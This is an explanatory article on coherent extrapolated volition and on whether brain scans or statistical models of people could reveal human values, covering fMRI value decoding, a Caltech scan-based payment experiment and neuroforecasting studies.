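# Working out what humanity would want by scanning brains or modelling a generic human

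## Two ways for an AI to learn what people would want

Some proposals for advanced AI would have the system act on what people would want if they were better informed, rather than on what they say they want. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put forward in 2004. Under CEV, a very powerful AI would do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be. To work that out, the AI would need to know a great deal about human minds, and it could learn this in two ways. The scanning route is to measure brains, or to run computer emulations built from the measurements. The modelling route is to fit a statistical model to what people choose, answer and write, then use it to predict decisions they have never been asked to make. Nobody has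 completed either route, though researchers have tried many of the parts.

### A request and the want behind it

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces the problem with an example in which one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box, and will later wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

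These descriptions require different evidence, which is easy to miss because in Fred's case they all point to the same box. Disappointment is a feeling, so someone could in principle check a forecast of it by measuring Fred's brain as he lifts the lid. His goal is a fact about him now. What he would say if he knew better is a counterfactual, which no instrument can measure, so somebody has to work it out from a model of how Fred decides.

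A *preference* is how a person ranks the options given his actual beliefs, so Fred prefers A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what he would choose if his mistakes did not affect the choice, which is B. *Extrapolation* means getting from preference to volition by taking a model of how the person decides, changing something in it (a false belief, too little time to think, poor self-knowledge) and working out the new choice. When the changes go well beyond one missing fact, the result is the person's *extrapolated volition*. *Aggregation* means turning many people's preferences or volitions into one decision, and the procedure for doing so is the *aggregation rule*.

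People extrapolate in this way all the time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you imagine what your friend would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator. This is harmless largely because the friend can complain on the spot if you guessed wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop at about this point. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky would let a CEV system, under different precautions, extrapolate further than people would readily follow.

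Choices alone do not reveal a volition. Suppose Fred's neighbour also asks for box A, but he knows where the diamond is and wants an empty box for his tools. If both men learn where the diamond is, Fred will switch to box B and the neighbour will stay with A. Someone who knew only their requests could not have predicted which man would switch, because that depends on what each man believed and wanted.

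Asking people what they want would often settle the question, but people don't reliably know their own reasons. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Very few of the men noticed. Those who missed the swap explained the choice anyway, and some who had picked a solemn face gave answers like "I like her smile". The experiment shows that people can fluently explain a choice with reasons that had nothing to do with it. However, the choice was quick and had no consequences, so the result is little evidence about whether people know that they want to stay alive or see their children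 do well.

Political representatives face an older version of this problem when they choose between following their constituents' stated opinions and using their own judgment on their constituents' behalf. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a paper about language models acting as representatives, compares this choice with the question of when an AI should obey an instruction and when it should serve the broader intent behind it. The paper treats extrapolated volition as a step beyond serving intent.

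### What the AI would need to know about each person

The 2004 paper allows for both routes. The AI's knowledge of a person could be "a complete readout of your brain-state" or only a rough model of that person's mind. The AI combines this with other knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond, and then does what Yudkowsky calls "something complicated" to produce an account of what the person wants.

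His best argument for looking inside the head again uses Fred, who decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and its history and finds that he simply hates Steve, and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. So Fred's volition does not include the murder. A survey would have recorded only the reason Fred gave.

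The example assumes, however, that the AI can already interpret the scan. A complete readout of a brain is a physical description of which cells are active and how strongly they connect. To infer from this that Fred hates Steve, the AI needs a theory of how brain states relate to hatred, belief and self-deception, and that theory is itself a model of human minds. The scanning route therefore includes some modelling from the start. It differs from the modelling route in where the data come from.

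Yudkowsky's first plan was very demanding because it called for a detailed model of each individual mind. He explained this when a questioner asked whether he meant to treat the volitions of current and historical humans as a data set and extend the trends. He wanted the AI to approximate what would happen if someone upgraded your mind by inserting new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year, and checked your opinion after you had grown up for another fifty years.

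But it defines a target, and Yudkowsky is fairly relaxed about how close the AI has to get. Many details about individuals might only make the forecast less certain (he calls this spread), or might not matter once the AI looks for what people agree on. If CEV only has to supply what he calls emergency first aid, even crude guesses based on very little information about people might get some aspects right. Cruder models are also ethically preferable, because a detailed enough simulation of you might be a conscious person, with its own claim not to be created and deleted for research. Banning such simulations could make individuals harder to predict but leave the population predictable. He imagines the AI reporting 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would, on a perfect extrapolation, agree with some proposition. He made up these figures as an illustration.

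If the AI's errors about different people are independent and each has a typical size $\sigma$, the error in the average over $n$ people is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is close to zero for billions of people. But a bias $b$ that affects every prediction in the same direction stays at $b$ however large $n$ becomes. Yudkowsky himself worries that models that stop short of being conscious might be systematically wrong, perhaps about what counts as conscious. The case for crude models therefore depends much more on whether the errors are shared across people than on how large they are.

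In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that Yudkowsky never made clear how the system would recognize human volition. He also charged Yudkowsky with inconsistency, because Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of basing an AI's values on expressions of happiness, saying the AI would fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, but then wrote of a system that changes its rules when people scream. The scream is probably a figure of speech, so this charge is weaker than it looks. The complaint about the missing method is fair, and Yudkowsky had already conceded in his paper that he was describing what he wanted and not how to do it.

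### Where the "idealized generic human" comes in

In the 2004 paper, modelling a generic human and doing what that human would want is a fallback, though readers sometimes take it to be CEV's main plan. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the extrapolation works as designed and the answer is terrible, for instance because most people would, on reflection, be content with a world in which anyone with computing power may create and torture conscious beings. He argues that the programmers may switch off a running CEV but must not keep adjusting it until they like the answer, since that would amount to taking over the world.

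After that, the programmers could start again from something other than actual humanity. He lists an idealized generic human, the same human with an initial push toward altruism, the same human with a push toward "transpersonal philosophy" (a term he does not explain), and an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse people who are all in the top bracket for niceness. He would allow the programmers only a few such attempts. He does not say how anyone would build the generic human. Somebody would have to decide which human traits are generic and what counts as idealizing them, and those two decisions would settle much of the answer.

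The later account on Arbital has a different fallback. It starts again from all existing humans but leaves out the parts of their extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power.

In statistics, a *generic human model* is a single model, fitted to a sample of people, that researchers use to predict people in general. It is supposed to match real people, and any difference is an error. Yudkowsky's generic human, however, is supposed to differ from real people, who by that stage have given an unacceptable answer. Anyone who confuses the two in a proposal can present a prediction error as a moral improvement.

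### Four designs that are easy to confuse

Each route has two versions, one where the AI has data on everybody and one where it has data on only some people. An *individual model*, also called a digital twin, is fitted to one named person's data.

| Design | What it needs as input | What its builders must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scan everyone | A brain measurement, or an emulation built on one, for every living person | A sound theory links brain states to wants, and the AI can collect the scans safely before it has learned human values |
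| Scan a sample | Brain measurements from some people, and a rule for applying the findings to the rest | The same theory holds, and people who were never in the scanner resemble those who were |
| Model each person | Every person's own choices, answers or writing | The record shows beliefs and goals as well as habits, and everyone has left a record |
| Model one generic person | Choices, answers or writing from a sample | One pattern describes people well enough for the decision at hand |

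Only universal scanning fits the first plan of 2004 without a further assumption about the people left out. But an AI is unsafe without human values, and it would have to examine eight billion brains before it acquired them. It could begin with a rough model drawn from books, conversation and psychology, and use that model to govern how it gathers more information. This is sensible, but it means that even those who prefer scanning would have to start with modelling.

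Modelling each person individually requires no brain scans, but some people have left too few records to model. CEV, as Arbital describes it, covers every living human, expressly including very young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. An infant has written nothing and answered no surveys. For people like these, the builders must either collect new data or fill the gap with guesses based on other people, which would make the individual model a generic one.

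A generic model can also be accurate about a group but useless for distinguishing between its members. If 60 of 100 villagers would choose box A, a model that gives each villager a 60% chance of choosing A predicts the total perfectly. But anyone who uses it to pick a box for each villager will pick A every time and be wrong about 40 of them.

### From neuroscience to text

For some years the people who took CEV most seriously expected knowledge of what people would want to come from brain science. Mitchell Porter, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, recalls that around 2010 he described CEV as basically applied neuroscience, and predicted that researchers would have a draft of human-friendly values, based on study of the brain, before anyone came close to building a general AI. His post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* proposes using cognitive neuroscience to find out exactly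 how humans make their choices, then idealizing that procedure by its own standards and building the result into an AI. He was arguing against colleagues who preferred to emulate some wise people on a computer and let them solve the problem. He thought whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as its owner would, was likely to arrive too late, after other kinds of AI.

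People's choices are inconsistent, and economists have struggled to recover a single set of values from them. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that the brain may contain several competing valuation systems, and that people who understood their own neurobiology might endorse only the one behind deliberate, goal-directed choice. If so, researchers might be able to extract consistent values directly from that system. Muehlhauser and Helm offered this as a direction for research and warned that values in the brain look dynamic, complex and hard to specify.

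Porter now regards the neuroscientific programme as one that hardly anyone pursued. Large language models have since provided a source of data about people that requires no scanner. The AI developer Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that learning to predict text should teach a model about minds. To continue a story about two friends, a system has to represent what each of them believes and wants. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs a model of Obama, and to continue an argument on a web forum, it has to simulate the participants, with their goals and personalities. If that is right, the same network can serve as a generic human model or a rough individual model, depending on the prompt. The argument concerns what good prediction requires and does not establish how accurate these models of people are. Predicting what Obama would say next is also not the same as knowing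 what he would want if he had better information.

Economists have started to use the idea. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) propose that a model trained on a large amount of human writing may reveal what people value in a life, such as income, longevity and working conditions. They study this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of people.

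### The steps both routes share

Whatever the source of the data, the work runs through input, extrapolation, aggregation and decision. Input covers the data about people and the model $m_i$ that the AI builds of how person $i$ decides. Extrapolation, written $E$, changes that model in the direction of better knowledge or longer thought and works out what the person would then want. An aggregation rule $A$ combines the answers. With individual models, from scans or from text, the result is

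$$A\big(E(m_1), E(m_2), \dots, E(m_n)\big).$$

With a generic model $g$, the AI computes only $E(g)$. Aggregation happens earlier, when the researchers fit one model to many people. The way their fitting procedure handles disagreement serves as the aggregation rule, though they may never have thought of it as a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. The AI also now extrapolates from a blend of people instead of blending their extrapolated wishes, and the two calculations may give different results.

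The AI decides whether to act in a separate step, because an answer about what people would want is not itself an instruction to act. In Yudkowsky's design, an AI that finds the extrapolation too uncertain or too contradictory either leaves the question pending and calls a programmer or shuts itself down.

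## Measuring what a person values with a brain scanner

The scanning route works only if a brain scan can show how much someone values something. Researchers have tried this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Krajbich (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value*, came closest to using such readings for a group decision. With Colin Camerer, John Ledyard and Antonio Rangel of the California Institute of Technology, he scanned people who had to say what a shared purchase was worth to them. The brain readings were only slightly more accurate than chance, but almost everyone answered truthfully.

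### How a scan becomes a reading of value

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, about 3 mm across in the Caltech study, and records a number for each one every few seconds. Each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, so the scanner cannot pick out single cells. The recording also doesn't show which activity reflects value, so researchers have to show a person options whose value to that person they already know, record the brain's responses, and train a program called a classifier to distinguish responses to high and low values. They then test the classifier on responses not used in training.

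Krajbich (2011) describes the procedure in his doctoral thesis. Participants each went through 50 trials in which only a dollar value appeared on a screen. To predict one trial, the researchers set it aside and used the other 49 to find the 100 voxels whose activity differed most between high and low values. They averaged each voxel's signal from three to seven seconds after the value appeared, because blood flow lags behind neural activity. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of data points, on the 49 trials and used it to label the remaining one high or low. They repeated this for every trial and counted how often the label was right.

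They had to choose the voxels afresh each time. If they had used all 50 trials to choose them, the trial they wanted to predict would have influenced the choice, and the accuracy would have looked better than it was. Krajbich says this mistake was pervasive in earlier work. As a further check, the researchers shuffled the high and low labels at random and repeated the analysis. Accuracy fell to 49.3%, which is what chance would give.

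A decoder can also estimate how much a person values something. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* reports a study of how 14 people valued single items and bundles. The researchers fitted a regression to the brain patterns and checked how well its predictions correlated with the participants' valuations in a part of the scan not used for fitting.

A single brain reading is usually a poor guide to what a person values. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted which of two food packages people would choose with at most 61.2% accuracy. *Common Sense in Choice* reports 59% accuracy for telling high-value lotteries from low-value ones. That figure is somewhat inflated because it averages only voxels that had passed a significance test. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

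### The free-rider problem

Suppose the residents of an apartment building agree to buy a swimming pool if it is worth more to them in total than it costs. Each household will pay in proportion to what it says the pool is worth. A keen swimmer has a reason to claim that she hardly cares, because her answer will reduce her bill but have little effect on whether the pool is bought, and if it is, she can use it however little she pays. If enough residents do the same, they will turn down a pool that would have made all of them better off. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it applies to any public good, meaning something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it.

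An ideal payment scheme would have four properties:

- The group buys the good exactly when its total benefit exceeds its cost (social efficiency).
- Each member does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do (dominant strategy incentive compatibility).
- The members' payments cover the cost without outside money (balanced budget).
- Nobody should expect to lose by taking part (voluntary participation).

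In the 1970s economists proved that no scheme can have all four. They assumed that the group knows only what its members choose to report. Krajbich and his co-authors dropped that assumption. If the group also has independent evidence about each member's value, even if it is poor, it can charge people more when their reports conflict with that evidence.

### The Caltech experiment

Ten people took part in the main experiment. The good was abstract, and at the start of each trial the researchers told each participant what it was worth to them, either $0 to $2 (low) or $8 to $10 (high), with equal odds. Participants earned that amount if the group bought the good. Groups had 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 members, and the good cost $5 per member. After seeing the value, group size and cost, participants had three seconds to report "high" or "low", and were free to lie. Each high report counted as $9 and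 each low report as $1, and the group bought the good if the total exceeded the cost, which happened when more than half the members reported high.

The researchers scanned people one at a time and grouped them afterwards. This did not affect the incentives, because nobody learned what anyone else had reported.

If the group bought the good, each member owed a tax that depended on the report and on the classifier's reading of the scan.

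| Report | Reading of the scan | Baseline tax |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Pays $1 |
| High | Low | Pays $16 |
| Low | High | Pays $30 |
| Low | Low | Receives $20 |

On top of this came an adjustment, the same for every member, that made the payments add up to the cost of the good.

In an earlier calibration experiment with 14 people, the classifier was right 60% of the time, and the researchers told the participants this. At that accuracy, someone with a high value expects a baseline tax of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 16 = 7$ dollars for an honest report and $0.6 \times 30 - 0.4 \times 20 = 10$ dollars for a false one. Someone with a low value expects to pay nothing for honesty and $10 for lying. If accuracy drops to about 55%, people with high values no longer gain by being honest.

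Participants reported honestly in 99.5% of trials with a high value and 96.5% of trials with a low one. Caltech's press release gave 98%, which matches the average. Most false reports came from people with low values who claimed high ones. That is the opposite of free-riding, so they were probably mistakes. The groups achieved 93% of the benefit that a planner who knew everyone's value could have achieved. The researchers calculated that the best possible scheme without scans that kept the other three properties would have reached 23%, but they did not test such a scheme on people.

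The classifier did worse in the main experiment than in the calibration experiment. It was right 56% of the time (279 of 500 readings), with a standard error of 4 percentage points. That is only one and a half standard errors above chance, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the scans revealed anything about value.

Honesty depended on what the participants believed about the scanner. When the researchers paid them to guess its accuracy, they guessed 64% on average. They had also attended an instruction session a day or two earlier, seen calculations showing that honesty paid best, and taken a quiz on the rules. The researchers needed this preparation to tell deliberate lying from confusion, but it means the 98% mainly shows that people follow an incentive once someone has explained it to them. A broken scanner that everyone trusted would probably have produced much the same result,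 since the participants got no feedback during the experiment.

The low accuracy is also a problem for voluntary participation. At 56% accuracy, the tax rates mean that an honest person with a low value should expect to lose a little by taking part. Krajbich argues in his thesis that participation was still voluntary in the required sense, because people's behaviour depends on the 64% accuracy they believed the scanner had. That belief explains why they would agree to join, but what they pay depends on the scanner's actual accuracy.

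The thesis also includes a more direct comparison, in which 30 students played under both an ordinary scheme and one with an extra signal of their value. Each student's value could be anything from 1 to 20, and the signal was a random number within 10 of it rather than a scanner reading. Without the signal, students understated their values by 5.5 on average, and the understatement grew from round to round. With it, they were almost perfectly honest, and efficiency rose from 88% to 99.95%. Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017), in *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design*, likewise found that the approach works with many possible values, and for the degrees of risk aversion and loss aversion that most of their participants showed. The economics therefore looks sound if a signal exists, but whether a brain scanner can supply one for real goods is a separate question.

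### Why a poor scanner can be enough

A simplified example, with one penalty in place of the four tax rates, shows how this works. A woman can gain $g$ by lying about her value. A scan reads her value correctly with probability $p$, and she pays a penalty $t$ if the reading and her report disagree. If she is honest, they disagree only when the scan is wrong, so she expects to pay $(1-p)t$. If she lies, they disagree when the scan is right, so she expects to pay $pt$. Honesty pays if the difference is at least as large as her gain from lying:

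$$pt - (1-p)t = (2p-1)t \ge g.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $g = \$5$, the penalty has to be at least $25. At $25, an honest person expects to pay $10 in penalties and a liar $15, and the $5 difference cancels the liar's gain. The minimum penalty would fall to $6.25 if the scanner were right 90% of the time and rise to $250 if it were right 51% of the time, and no penalty would work at 50%.

If a scanner is 60% accurate, four in ten people who tell the truth still have to pay $25. A group can return the money in equal shares, as the Caltech scheme in effect did, but those four still end up worse off than the other six. This would matter more outside the laboratory, where the sums are larger and people dislike risk.

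In this example, the scan can check a report but cannot replace it. If the group relied on the scans alone, it would record the wrong value for 40 people in every 100. The group learns people's values from their reports, and the scan gives people a reason to report truthfully.

Any other signal that helps predict a person's value would also work. Krajbich suggests pupil dilation or facial muscle activity, which are cheaper to measure, and notes that a planner could even use predictions from people's past behaviour or demographic data. Because people must not be able to manipulate the signal, the planner would then have to collect the data covertly, which is hard to reconcile with privacy.

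### Scanning a sample instead of holding a vote

In the Caltech press release, Rangel imagined a future in which the government scans a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway to see whether it is worth the money, instead of holding a vote on funding it.

A planner could scan only a random sample of people and still give everyone a say. Krajbich's thesis describes a version in which everyone reports a value without knowing who will be scanned. The planner then scans a random share of the group and multiplies the penalties to make up for the people not scanned. If the planner in the simplified example scanned one person in ten, the $25 penalty would become $250.

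Rangel's highway proposal is more ambitious because it replaces the vote, so the scans themselves have to show what people value. Suppose a share $h$ of the population values the road highly, and the scanner is right with probability $p$ about everyone. The share of scans that read "high" is then $s = ph + (1-p)(1-h)$, and the planner can recover $h$ from

$$h = \frac{s - (1-p)}{2p - 1}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, the denominator is 0.2, so any sampling error in $s$ becomes five times as large in $h$. The planner would have to scan 2,500 people to match the precision of honest answers from 100.

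The planner also has to know $p$. Suppose that 70% of people value the road highly and that the scanner is really 56% accurate, but the planner assumes 60%. Then 52.4% of scans will read "high", and the planner will conclude that 62% of people value the road highly. Scanning more people will not correct this error, because the planner applies the same wrong accuracy to every scan. Predicting a whole market's behaviour from a few scans raises further problems, but they too depend on how the readings relate to what people do.

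### Values that nobody assigned

The Caltech classifier could learn because the researchers had assigned the values themselves and so knew the right answers. Nobody can assign the value a person places on a highway or a clean river. The classifier learned to distinguish brain activity after a person saw a number near $9 from activity after a number near $1. Because it could use voxels anywhere in the brain, it may have relied partly on the look of the digits or their size, and not on how much the person wanted the money.

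Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, scanned 30 people while they looked at snack foods, consumer goods, everyday activities and proposals to protect the environment, with six examples of each. Afterwards the participants bid for the snacks in an auction that rewarded honest bids, chose between the consumer goods, rated the activities for pleasantness, and said which increases in their utility bills they would accept for the environmental proposals. The values people gave to the everyday activities, snacks and consumer goods correlated with activity in one or both of two brain regions that earlier studies had linked to valuation, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and the ventral striatum (deep in the brain). The researchers found no such relationship for the environmental proposals. Participants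 were willing to pay more for the proposals than for the snacks, but the proposals produced less activity in both regions.

This counts against the highway idea, because an environmental proposal resembles a highway much more than a snack does. But it does not show that brains lack a signal for such values. The answers about utility bills were hypothetical, each proposal appeared for only two seconds at a time, and Khaw and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may have missed a weak signal. With only six proposals, the correlation of 0.34 between average activity and average stated value is compatible with no relationship or with quite a strong one. Participants gave consistent answers when the researchers repeated the questions, so the stated values were not just noise.

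For real goods, then, the "known" values have to come from bids, choices or ratings. Scans could still help where choice data are missing. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, recorded people's brain responses to items while they were not making any decision, and used these to predict what they would choose. The predictions worked for new items and new groups of people, well enough to show that the method is feasible. But a decoder trained on choices learns to predict choices, including bad ones. If hungry people bid too much for snacks, the decoder will treat the inflated bids as correct.

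### The same pattern can have several causes

Even an accurate decoder may respond to something other than what its name suggests. *A multivariate brain signature for reward* (2023) describes a whole-brain pattern of activity that separates rewarding from negative feedback with 92% accuracy. The pattern passed a test of specificity by not responding to differences in disgust. But it also appeared when people passively looked at faces, whether the expressions were positive or negative. The researchers link this to morbid curiosity and suggest that the pattern may relate to seeking information. An AI that took the pattern as a sign of approval would conclude that people like seeing distressed faces.

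A decoder may also fail to show whose value it is reading. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* trained classifiers on people who were choosing for themselves, either between sooner and later rewards or between risky ones. The classifiers also performed better than chance when the same people were choosing on someone else's behalf. If a father is choosing for his daughter, then, a high reading could reflect what he wants or what he thinks she wants.

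Khaw and colleagues also found a signal in this region, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. In 12 participants whom they chose after seeing the data, its activity correlated with the stated values of the environmental proposals. They were reluctant to call this a value signal because earlier research had tied the region to cognitive control and to switching between strategies. Someone who started from the study of choices for oneself and others might well have called it one. Both interpretations came from other experiments, and the scan could not show which was right.

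### Using one person's decoder on another

The Caltech classifier learned about each participant from that participant's own trials. An AI would need a decoder that transfers from one brain to another if it scanned only a sample of people or had to read a new person without a long training session.

Brain patterns for simple distinctions do transfer between people. In *Diminished prospective mental representations of reward mediate reward learning strategies among youth*, a classifier trained on the other participants could tell better than chance whether a left-out participant had received a reward or a loss. *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial of TNF antagonism for motivational anhedonia*, a drug trial in depressed patients, took a pattern trained to separate wins from losses of money and applied it to a different task in a separate sample of healthy people. The pattern was much stronger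 when the options were valuable to them than when they were not (a standardized difference of 1.05).

Some recent accuracies are much higher than the 56% at Caltech. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* tested four brain patterns for thinking about oneself and other people on seven new samples, which included adolescents and people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Average accuracy ranged from 77% to 98%. However, the decoder had an easier task, because it compared two images from the same person, each summarizing many moments of scanning, and picked the one that belonged to a given condition. The Caltech classifier had to label a single moment with nothing to compare it to. Decoding a voter's opinion of one highway is more like the Caltech task, unless she is shown the highway dozens of times.

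Brain maps of value may also transfer less well to new people than maps of other mental quantities. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* compared maps from its original sample with maps from a more diverse group of 47 new people. The maps for subjective value correlated at 0.42, against 0.55 and 0.72 for two other quantities in the same model. Accuracy can also differ between groups. *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value* found that value was harder to decode from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in people with opioid addiction. A government that relied on scans would measure these people's wishes less accurately than everyone else's, even if it chose its sample carefully.

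A decoder that works on new people can still fail on a new task. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* applied an established decoder of negative emotion to data from 730 people. The decoder responded strongly when they were experiencing negative emotion. When they tried to reinterpret the situation to feel better, its reading should have fallen, but it rose slightly. Perhaps the reinterpretation did not help, or perhaps the decoder also responds to mental effort, and the reading alone cannot show which.

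Everything so far concerns a person's state at a given moment. Lasting traits, such as how generous someone is, are much harder to infer from differences between brains. In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Marek and colleagues concluded that finding reliable links between brain measures and traits requires samples of thousands of people, because the correlations are small. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 780 people, and halving the correlation roughly quadruples that number. An AI would usually learn more about what kind of person Fred is by talking to him than by scanning his brain.

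There are exceptions, at least for a specific task and brain region. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* studied 199 people as they learned to earn a reward. Activity in one small region during learning predicted whether, once the reward had lost its value, a person would act out of habit or for the sake of the outcome. The prediction also held in two other groups, one of them psychiatric patients.

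### Training an AI on brain data

Some AI safety researchers have proposed using recordings like these to train AI systems. A system that learns from human approval usually gets very little information from each judgement, perhaps a rating or a choice between two answers. A brain recording might also show that the person found an answer funny, slightly disgusting and not quite convincing. Few people could report their reactions on a dozen such scales at once. Another proposal is to train a model to reproduce both what people write and the brain activity that accompanies it, in the hope that the model will think about the sentences in a more human way. The most ambitious proposal is to use brain data to narrow down which values could explain a person's behaviour.

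For the first two proposals to be practical, the recordings must improve on cheaper methods. Someone has to match the brain signals to amusement or disgust before an AI can use them, and the obvious way is to ask people how they feel. It might be simpler just to ask for more detailed ratings, or to measure skin conductance with a watch. Scanners outside the skull cannot record single neurons, and implants that can do so require surgery and damage some of the surrounding tissue.

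The best argument for using brain data to learn values is that it could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Fred expected a diamond in box A and his neighbour wanted an empty box, so they made the same request, but their brains presumably differ. In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues are working on a theory that would use such differences. It relies on a signal in the ventral striatum that reflects the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. When the box turned out to be empty, Fred's signal should drop and his neighbour's should not. Research on habits is also encouraging, because a scanner that could detect when someone is acting from habit would help to isolate the goal-directed values that Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to extract.

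More data does not by itself separate values from errors. A perfect decoder pointed at Fred just before he chooses would show that he places a high value on box A, because at that moment he does. The signal already includes his mistake about the diamond. To conclude that he would want box B, the AI would also have to read his belief about where the diamond is, recognize it as a belief, and apply a rule that it should correct false beliefs and leave desires alone. That rule seems obvious in Fred's case, but much less so for a man who smokes from habit and enjoys it, or for a woman whose loyalty to her brother survives everything she learns about him. A scan might show the habit and the loyalty in great detail without showing whether either is a mistake. An AI that infers values from behaviour faces the same problem, and brain activity is in this respect a more detailed record of behaviour.

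Extra data can even make matters worse. If an AI wrongly treats cravings as values, each further scan will make its estimate of the cravings more precise. The AI will become more confident about what the man wants and see less reason to ask him.

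## Forecasting a whole population from a few scanned brains

A single brain reading is a poor guide to what one person values, but an average over many people may be useful. In *neuroforecasting*, researchers scan a few dozen volunteers as they look at the same options, average their brain responses to each option, and use the averages to predict what thousands of other people will choose. These averages have sometimes predicted strangers' choices when the volunteers' own choices could not. But the forecasts are only modestly accurate, and they mostly concern which films, videos and appeals attract people at first sight. That may be quite different from what people would want on reflection.

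The researchers only need some part of the brain to respond more strongly, on average, to the options that later do well, so they do not have to decode anyone's opinion.

### Thirty volunteers and 36 films

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, tried this with Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects that need to reach a funding target. They chose 36 documentary films that were still raising money. They scanned 30 volunteers with fMRI while showing them each project's picture for two seconds and its description for six. The volunteers then had four seconds to say whether they would fund it. Each volunteer had $5 to spend, and one decision, picked at random, counted for real. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 projects had reached their targets.

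Two brain regions were more active when a volunteer was about to say yes. One was the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds when people anticipate something good. The other was the medial prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with weighing up considerations. Only the nucleus accumbens also forecast what happened on Kickstarter, with higher average activity for the films that later succeeded. The volunteers' choices had no significant relationship with the outcome, and neither did their ratings of how much they liked each project or how likely it was to succeed.

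A model that used activity in a few brain regions classified 59.1% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 52.9% for a model that used the volunteers' choices and ratings. A model that could use activity from anywhere in the brain reached 67%. In a second study, with 32 volunteers and another 36 projects, the regional brain model scored 61.1% and the choice model 55.8%.

The order was reversed for the volunteers' own funding decisions. Their ratings predicted these decisions with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in the brain regions.

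These accuracies look weaker next to some simple alternatives. In the first study, 10 of the 12 projects with a face in the picture reached their target, compared with 2 of the 12 that showed a place and 6 of the 12 that showed mainly text. Someone who predicted success for every face and failure for every place, and tossed a coin for the rest, would expect to get 26 of the 36 right, or 72%, which is better than the whole-brain model did. However, that rule was chosen with hindsight, and activity in the nucleus accumbens still forecast funding after the researchers took the type of picture into account.

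In the second study, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so always predicting failure would have been right 61.1% of the time, as often as the brain model. The researchers compared the model's accuracy with a chance level of 50%. That comparison is fair only if they balanced the successes and failures, and they describe doing this only for their predictions of individual choices.

### Crowds that do and do not resemble the volunteers

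Pollsters expect an unrepresentative sample to mislead them. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) tested whether this problem affects forecasts from brain activity as much as forecasts from choices. They reused scans of 32 people who had looked at Kickstarter films and 33 who had watched YouTube videos. They then recruited two new groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one, 2,956 people chose between pairs of the 36 films. In the other, 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of each of 32 videos and said whether they wanted to continue.

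The researchers divided each crowd into quarters by how closely its members resembled the scanned volunteers in age, sex, education, employment and similar traits. They reported how much of the variation in the options' popularity each model accounted for, where 100% would be a perfect fit, but not how often its forecasts were right.

| Crowd | Model using volunteers' choices | Model using volunteers' brain activity |
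|---|---|---|
| Films, everyone | 10% | 25% |
| Films, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% |
| Films, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% |
| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 22% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% |

For the films, choices did about as well as brain activity when the crowd resembled the volunteers, and a model with both accounted for 36%. In the least similar quarter, choices lost most of their predictive value but brain activity did not. For the videos, the volunteers' choices did not help with forecasts for any crowd. The 4% in the last row reflects a slight tendency for the videos that volunteers chose to be less popular. A test across both experiments found that forecasts from choices depended more on similarity than forecasts from brain activity did, but only the film experiment had a useful choice-based forecast that got worse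 as similarity fell.

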